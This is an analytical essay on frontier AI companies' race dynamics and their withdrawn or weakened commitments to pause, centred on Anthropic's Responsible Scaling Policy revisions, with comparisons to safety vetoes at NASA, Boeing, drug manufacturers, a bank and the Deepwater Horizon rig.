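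The model is heavily simplified. It assumes a single race with one prize, in which only the winner's precautions matter and more safety always means less speed. Real AI companies overtake each other repeatedly, and those in second place still have customers.

The assumptions used by Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to a case they don't consider, in which one team publicly binds itself to complete safety, as a company with a firm internal veto might. In the example with two teams that know nothing about capabilities, the other team wins with probability 1 − y²/2 if it chooses a safety level of y. Its expected payoff is y(1 − y²/2), which is highest when y is about 0.82. It is more careful than before because it doesn't need to take as much risk to win, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

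The team that bound itself wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Once its rival has relaxed, however, the team would do even better by breaking its promise. The rival will therefore relax only if it believes the promise can't be broken, which is a good argument for a veto that executives can't override. The benefit would be smaller with many rivals, because they would still be racing each other.

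*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can also decide to stop. As they improve their technology, their profits rise, but so does the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. While the risk is low, each company prefers to continue regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

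If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from going a little further, with the rival standing still, no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, one that stops alone may wait too long for the other to follow, and in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. This happens in every equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

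Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, though, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This is consistent with the earlier finding on information, since learning how strong a rival is has a different effect from learning that it has stopped.

The companies' leaders describe similar conditions. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

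Other theorists disagree about whether racing is in a company's own interest. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be, because everyone would suffer it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the racer's own risks, that people overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

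### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop and later withdrew it. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described in the second version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready.

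At the time, supporters presented this as a workable alternative to the general moratorium that some campaigners wanted. An Anthropic researcher wrote a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. According to GovAI, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause, which the company later widened. GovAI traces the wording in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition could hardly have met that test. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

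Anthropic also made smaller retreats. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define each safety level's tests before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for its third level to exclude sophisticated insiders, and activated that level's protections the same month. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the dangers in question didn't justify guarding against such insiders. Critics saw a pattern, and a post around the release of Claude 4 Opus was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

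Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued on February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use the same day, but the timing looks like a coincidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had started pushing for the change a year earlier. He had also helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the original idea of such policies in 2023.

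GovAI describes the change in Anthropic's policy as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

### Why did Anthropic drop it?

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

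Anthropic also admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it thought one likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence in the July 2026 version. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise because of a dilemma it expected but had not yet faced.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons, where it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low but had no good evidence that the risk was high. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it would need for future models. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against state-backed hackers as "currently not possible".

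Karnofsky also objected to the pressure the old policy put on Anthropic's judgements about risk, a reason that has less to do with careless rivals. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models weren't that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he no longer wanted it to work under that pressure.

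This argument is more persuasive than the one about rivals, because Karnofsky was describing something he had experienced. It applies to any internal veto that depends on the company's own test results, since the more a stop would hurt the company, the more reason staff have to avoid finding grounds for one. Anthropic could have addressed this without removing the stop, by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

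The old promise also did some good without ever leading to a pause. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He expects public targets, embarrassment and performance reviews to provide enough pressure from now on, and they may, but a team that misses a target will no longer delay a new model's release.

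### What do companies promise now?

In an appendix to the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

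A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that fell short of this standard wouldn't trigger either promise, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

A third promise is to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it costs about the same or less, but this doesn't necessarily require a delay. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

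OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clauses about rivals too. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Policy | What rivals would have to do | What the company could or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | It could loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | It could lower its protections and would press the US government to act |
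| Anthropic, July 2026 | Be far behind, or have contained the risk of catastrophe | It must delay a highly capable model until it meets the required standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards | It could lower its safeguards, but must announce this and remain more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | It might not adopt its own |

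The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's release has the most conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had announced the change. The clause in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is much looser, because it doesn't specify how many rivals must refuse to adopt safeguards or how far the company could then lower its own.

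Anthropic's two promises to delay fit the inequality reasonably well. If no competitor is close, few users can switch to an equivalent model, so s is small. If all competitors have contained the risk, q is small. In both cases, waiting probably reduces the total risk.

Anthropic's promises to delay leave out another situation in which waiting would help. If Anthropic and its rivals all sell models with the same 2% risk, and a delay by Anthropic would lead 80% of its users to switch to a rival and the rest to go without, the delay reduces the risk to 1.6%. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in this situation, because it isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't safe. This is probably the most likely situation for a company in a close race.

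Karnofsky sees the appendix as a way to signal intentions, not as a solution to the coordination problem. He wrote that Anthropic finds it very hard to learn how well competitors manage their risks, and sometimes even how capable their models are. A company in that position will seldom have the "clear" or "strong" evidence that would oblige it to wait.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

The escape clause gives Anthropic a partial defence. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the commitment depended on what competitors did, and companies often revise their policies. But Anthropic removed the commitment without invoking the clause, before any competitor had forced it to, so it never had to show that the conditions for an exception had been met.

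Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea and regrets that the original policy seemed to contain them. He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He argued that this would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and that other companies would have learned from a last-minute exception that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient.

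The METR proposal that Karnofsky helped with in 2023 set a higher standard for a company that carried on because of its rivals. The company was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because the evidence of danger is likely to remain unclear for a long time. Anthropic's new policy keeps part of the idea. If the company justifies going ahead by citing the risks that rivals already pose, it must explain the comparison in a risk report and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

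Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to agree with most of it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They thought it better for the company to admit that it wouldn't than to leave the promise in place and invoke the escape clause later. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

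Their approval was limited because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They pointed out that the company could have made other promises without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for more capable models. They also argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

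Less sympathetic critics thought the commitment Anthropic was giving up had never been real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the earlier policy a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She had long objected that the policy focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm current models do.

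Weakening a commitment also affects other companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned that weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories the lowest of four ratings for resilience, partly because rivals can save money by doing less. That rating is one analyst's judgement and largely concerns policies that predate the February rewrite.

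Something like this cycle may have happened with military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Competition is a plausible cause, but so are a changed political mood and a sincere wish to help democracies defend themselves. Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits shows that a company can stop loosening its rules, at least for a while.

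### Would a pause have prompted others to act?

In defence of the old commitment, GovAI argues that a company sends a more credible warning by giving up revenue to stop its own work than by publishing an alarming report. It says a pause could have pushed governments and competitors into tackling the collective problem, whereas a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention. On this view, the promise was most valuable in the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping it.

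Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate. He thinks a company that paused alone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. He also thinks a company that could still win is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out.

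He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, and has written a private document about them. But he has little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to stopping.

The race models suggest that this disagreement depends on how rivals would respond. In the two-team example, the rival also treats the other side's restraint as an opportunity, but it uses some of it to be more careful. For that to happen in practice, the rival must fear a disaster and not have several other competitors to worry about. According to Fudenberg and Koh's results, it must also find out quickly that the other company has stopped. A company can announce that it has paused training, but outsiders can't easily verify the pause.

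Events in September 2026 provide a little evidence. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and the leaders of several AI companies supported a call to slow down. The federal government wasn't persuaded. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Karnofsky would probably have predicted this. But OpenAI's pause was short and its models stayed on sale, so it sent a much weaker signal than Anthropic had once promised to send.

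### The November 2026 statement

The sharpest public attack on Anthropic came from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," the nonprofit wrote in a statement. At least 80 prominent people had signed it by then, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control.

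The February rewrite was central to the charge. In Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens its earlier commitments. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI faster. Because Verdon signed, the statement can't be read as a general endorsement of pausing. The signatories agreed that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, but some would have disliked the old promise even more.

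Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, accused Anthropic of boasting to investors about the process it warns the public about. The company's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are unsafe, but it makes it harder for the company to present competition as something others impose on it.

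This exposes a weakness in Anthropic's argument, because the inequality treats the rival's risk, q, as fixed when Anthropic's own speed helps determine it. If OpenAI skips a month of testing because a new Claude model is about to appear, Anthropic has raised the risk that it then cites as a reason not to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought each was more focused on beating its competitors than on safety.

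Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion after the statement, according to Mint, so breaking its promise evidently didn't cut off its access to capital. It is unknown whether keeping the promise would have done so, because Anthropic dropped the commitment before it had to act on it.

### Does Anthropic's argument hold?

Nobody appears to have measured any of the three quantities in the inequality. Anthropic doesn't know r for its own models with any precision. Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high biological risk more than nine months after activating its third level of protections, despite a large randomised trial. Anthropic knows even less about q, because it lacks inside information about its competitors.

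There is only scattered evidence on s, the share of users who would switch, though it should be the easiest variable to estimate. The Defense Department replaced Claude almost completely, so s was close to 1 for that customer. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, s was probably low at first for anyone who needed its hacking abilities. Most releases presumably fall in between.

Anthropic's case also depends on something that the inequality leaves out. It fears that a long pause would cost it the ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. If losing that ability adds b to the overall risk, and if the example set by the pause reduces the risk by g, the pause is harmful when

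s × q + b − g > r.

In the example of the rival with the same 2% risk, the delay brought the total down to 1.6%. But if b exceeds g by more than 0.4 percentage points, the delay becomes harmful. Anthropic thinks b is large and g is small, while those who wanted it to keep its promise tend to think the reverse. Neither side can measure either quantity, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the world needs it at the frontier.

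The argument also depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster occurs when the most advanced technology crosses some unknown threshold, no matter which company develops it. If that's right, a company that stops alone while an equally advanced rival continues prevents nothing. But some dangers come from one company's mistakes. A pause at OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in even if every other company had continued.

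The length of the pause matters at least as much. Karnofsky worried about a pause that might have lasted years, because the old policy could have required security that nobody yet knows how to provide. In that time a company could well lose its researchers, its customers and its place at the frontier. A delay of a few weeks is less likely to do such damage, and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have discouraged OpenAI's investors.

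Anthropic's reasoning is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short delay to fix a known problem. Anthropic could have given up the promise of an open-ended pause and kept a firm promise of short delays, but it has committed to neither for any model below its "highly capable" threshold.

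## How do other hazardous industries protect a power to stop from within?

Even a promise limited to short delays needs someone inside the company to enforce it while colleagues push to go ahead. Spaceflight, aviation, medicine, banking and oil drilling have long given employees this job. Their vetoes have held up best where the law requires an insider's approval and every competitor needs the same approval. Vetoes have done worst where the checkers had to get their money or information from the managers they were checking.

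### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended that NASA postpone the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each rocket, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal in time. Forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit, and no shuttle had flown with rings colder than 53°F.

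Thiokol paid the engineers, and its executives could overrule them. But the company itself had something close to a veto over the launch, because NASA could go ahead only if Thiokol withdrew its recommendation not to launch. In testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, people on that evening's conference call recalled that George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

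Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, argued for a delay until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

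Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the rockets would fail, and they couldn't. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no data to do it with. Requiring engineers to prove that a launch is dangerous, rather than that it's safe, turns missing data from a reason to wait into a reason to launch.

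The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the evidence, and Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. The managers may well have convinced themselves, but Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break.

NASA officials with the power to stop the launch didn't know about the argument. Mulloy's office had also placed a formal constraint on launches after finding seal damage in 1985, but he then waived it for six flights in a row without the top managers knowing. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature concern. He had formal authority but lacked the facts, a weakness that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

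The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted, in a chapter on the "silent safety program", that nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. The agency's Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware.

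These arrangements had consequences well before that night. Only one of the first nine shuttle flights had damage to the seals, but more than half of the later ones did. Nobody had assembled the data, although Marshall's head of quality admitted afterwards that the pattern "jumps off the page" once someone does.

### Who paid NASA's safety staff?

After the accident, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme went on paying for much of the safety work. Government auditors objected in 1990, and NASA didn't change the arrangement. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and another seven astronauts died.

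The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's programmes bought safety services from its centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it got. The safety experts' livelihoods depended on the managers they oversaw. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was supposed to assess his own activities independently. About three-quarters of the components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew had waivers (3,233 of 4,222).

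While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. NASA had again reversed the burden of proof, 17 years after Challenger. The safety staff in the meetings were largely silent.

The pressure on NASA over Columbia's mission came from tight budgets and the schedule for building the International Space Station, not from a rival that could fly the mission instead. Competition makes a safety veto harder to keep, but managers would still have other reasons to ignore a checker if AI companies agreed to stop competing.

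The board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. An earlier task force had gone further, proposing that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to every launch, giving it a veto. The board thought this proposal was imperfect but agreed that an independent group needed the power to halt preparations.

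The board's main model was the US Navy. In the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, people who don't manage budgets or schedules control the technical requirements. The director serves for at least eight years, which makes it difficult to remove them over one unpopular decision. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to examine the question more critically. By 2003, the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Training and good design may explain that record as much as the separation of powers does. The board also acknowledged that the Navy's missions differ from NASA's.

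The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected resistance inside NASA and wrote that the "changes we recommend will be difficult to accomplish". NASA eventually carried out most of this recommendation. Its governance handbook (NASA, 2023) describes separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which the agency appoints and funds separately from the programmes they oversee. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, these authorities approve any waiver of the requirements they are responsible for.

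A programme manager at NASA can't overrule a technical authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that a dispute between them can go up the hierarchy to the Administrator, who delegates the technical authorities their power and also answers to the president for the agency's results. The technical authorities therefore have a veto over a programme but not over NASA, and the programme side kept the power to approve launch readiness.

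### The arrangement under pressure

These powers faced a difficult test in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the way, and NASA had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in it. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' account of what followed. Leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme seemed ready to accept the risk before the engineers had finished their work. The technical authorities felt that the programme undervalued or ignored their views, and one person told investigators that colleagues had asked, "Why bother?" It took "governance intervention" to get more analysis done before the decision.

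Separate funding had made these people independent but hadn't got the programme's leaders to listen to them. Still, the outcome was much better than in 1986 or 2003. Starliner returned empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX spacecraft.

NASA was an unusual customer. It wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so a decision against Starliner threatened something the agency itself valued. When it released the report in February 2026, NASA admitted that this aim had influenced engineering decisions. The investigators found that it had sometimes put the programme's survival ahead of safety, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that more than 30 launch attempts had also led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

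But having a second supplier also made refusing much easier. NASA could reject Starliner for the return trip without stranding anyone permanently, because SpaceX's spacecraft was available. A substitute undermines a veto when it is just as dangerous as the thing refused, but SpaceX's spacecraft was safer, so having it available helped the people who wanted to say no.

### Boeing's employees who certified for the regulator

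The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of this work on its behalf. They can withhold approval of a design that doesn't meet the rules. Boeing paid its authorised employees and, from 2009, also selected them. Before then, the FAA appointed them and they reported directly to it.

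Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy commercial pressure. Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its competing aircraft, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive pilot training. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

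*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) described several cases in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2013, for example, staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the authorised employees agreed.

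The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, but even half of 39% would be a serious problem for a certification system. The employees couldn't rely on the FAA to back them either, because its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

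Rosenbacke and colleagues blame the crashes on a regulator that let a manufacturer check its own aircraft. That is fair but incomplete, because the United States had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. The 2009 change, which moved the choice of certifiers from the regulator to the company, seems a more specific weakness.

Congress partly reversed that change in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the certifiers a manufacturer picks. Supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties, and the certifiers can speak directly to the FAA, but the company still pays them. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganised system reduced opportunities for retaliation but still allowed it, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to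 lay off first.

### A veto that every medicine maker has

Drug companies have a more durable arrangement. In the United States, the regulation 21 CFR 211.22 requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished medicines. The unit also reviews production records and approves the specifications a product must meet. The sales department can't lawfully sell a batch that the unit has rejected.

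The company pays the quality unit's staff, and the regulation has no special rules for appointing or dismissing them. Their main protection is the legal risk the company would take by ignoring them. Under US law, a medicine made in violation of the manufacturing rules is adulterated even if it is harmless, and selling it is a crime. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an executive with the power to prevent such a violation can be guilty without having taken part in it. Executives therefore have a personal reason to hesitate before overruling the unit.

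In the European Union, the power to block the release of medicines belongs to an individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a suitable degree and practical experience. This person must certify that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the product's authorisation. The company can't release a batch without that certification. The company employs the Qualified Person and can dismiss them, but it has to tell the regulator about a replacement, immediately if the change is unexpected. A Qualified Person who neglects the job can face disciplinary proceedings and suspension, so a replacement has good reason to be careful too.

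The veto holds largely because every competitor has one. A company that rejects a batch loses what it spent making it and perhaps some sales, but its customers can't turn to a rival that is free to skip the check. In the earlier inequality, the law keeps q, the risk from the rival's product, low. Rejection also costs careful manufacturers less, because they make fewer bad batches. If one company has to reject 1% of its output and another 5%, the rule gives the first an advantage, so competition rewards companies for making their products well.

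Giving quality units the same legal power doesn't guarantee that they are equally strict, however. A lenient unit saves its employer money until an inspector notices. The generic drug maker Ranbaxy had quality staff, but its US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to selling adulterated medicines and making false statements to the government. It agreed to pay $500 million. The veto needs regular inspections to back it up, and penalties large enough that companies expect to lose money by cheating.

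### What happened to a bank's risk officer?

Paul Moore had no comparable protection. From 2002 he was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. His job was to check whether the business followed the rules and to challenge it if it didn't. He could warn the board but had no veto over lending or sales. By his account, he told the directors that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004 and replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk management.

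Crosby denied that the warnings were the reason and described the change as part of a reorganisation. The accounting firm KPMG investigated for the bank and rejected Moore's claims, but it was also the bank's auditor and so depended on the company it was checking. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and Lloyds took it over in a rescue. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator in February 2009, after Moore told his story to a parliamentary committee.

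HBOS might have failed even if it had kept Moore, because his warnings were mostly about selling to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies, especially in property. But the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the bank's central risk function had been weak by design, so his dismissal was probably not an isolated mistake. A successor who knew why he had left would also have had a reason to keep quiet.

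One dismissal can't show whether strong risk officers prevent losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied this question in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, using data on just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk management based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five highest paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also reflected the banking experience of the directors on the risk committee and how often the committee met.

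Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had less tail risk, measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year. The higher returns suggest that a strong checker need not make a company uncompetitive.

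Cautious banks may appoint powerful risk officers and also take fewer risks for other reasons, so the officers may not be why these banks take less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but they couldn't assign risk officers to banks at random. Their score also measures status rather than the power to refuse, and a well-paid officer can have a lot of influence without a veto. Finally, the study can't separate the officer's effect from that of an experienced, active committee.

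European law now gives such officers some protection against what happened to Moore. Under a 2013 directive on bank capital, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise its executives. That stops a chief executive from acting alone, but the directors can still approve the dismissal.

### Everyone on the rig could stop the job

The Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had policies that let any worker stop a job they thought was unsafe. On paper this was the broadest power to stop work in any of these industries, because workers didn't need a particular rank or permission to use it. But on April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

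That afternoon and evening, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it rose again, which would suggest a leak. It rose repeatedly, to as much as 1,400 pounds per square inch, when the gauge should have stayed at zero. A second pipe showed no flow. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the difference and decided the well had passed. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), neither government rules nor written industry standards explained how to run or interpret this test.

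The workers then began replacing the heavy drilling mud in the well with seawater, which removed much of the weight holding the oil and gas down. Pressure readings showed signs of trouble from about 9 p.m. Around 9:30, the crew shut off the pumps to investigate an odd reading, so they were willing to stop work when something seemed wrong. But they still didn't realise that the well was flowing. Mud was spilling onto the rig about ten minutes later, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

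Lack of understanding therefore explains more than fear does, although fear may have contributed. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of the crew members questioned felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The job was also weeks late and tens of millions of dollars over budget. A worker who doubted the test would have had to contradict more senior people who had already explained the result, on a rig that cost roughly a million dollars a day to run.

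Giving everyone the power to stop work also means that no particular person has to decide whether it should continue. Work goes on unless somebody objects, and each person may assume that someone better informed would have objected if there were a problem. A medicine, by contrast, can't leave the factory until a specific person or unit approves it.

Giving everyone the power to stop work can be effective when people use it often. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Workers there get plenty of practice, and a short stop on a car line costs far less than halting an offshore well. In 2013, the US offshore regulator made stop-work authority compulsory and required each operation to have a person with final responsibility for decisions. The second addresses confusion about who is in charge, but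 neither requirement helps if everyone misreads the same test.

### Which protections made a difference?

| Who could object or stop | Who paid them | Who chose or could remove them | Who could overrule them | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers, 1986 | Thiokol | Thiokol | Thiokol's executives | Executives reversed the recommendation |
| NASA's safety staff, 2003 | Largely the shuttle programme | NASA's centres and programmes | Programme managers | They were mostly silent |
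| NASA's technical authorities, 2024 | NASA, outside the programme's budget | NASA, separately from the programme | The Administrator | They felt ignored, but the crew came home in another spacecraft |
| Boeing's certifiers, before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA formally, and Boeing's managers through pressure | Many perceived undue pressure, and some failed to represent the FAA |
| US drug quality units | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Nobody in the company, lawfully | The power is routine, but some companies cheat |
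| EU Qualified Persons | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which must report a replacement | Nobody in the company, lawfully | Their certification remains a condition of release |
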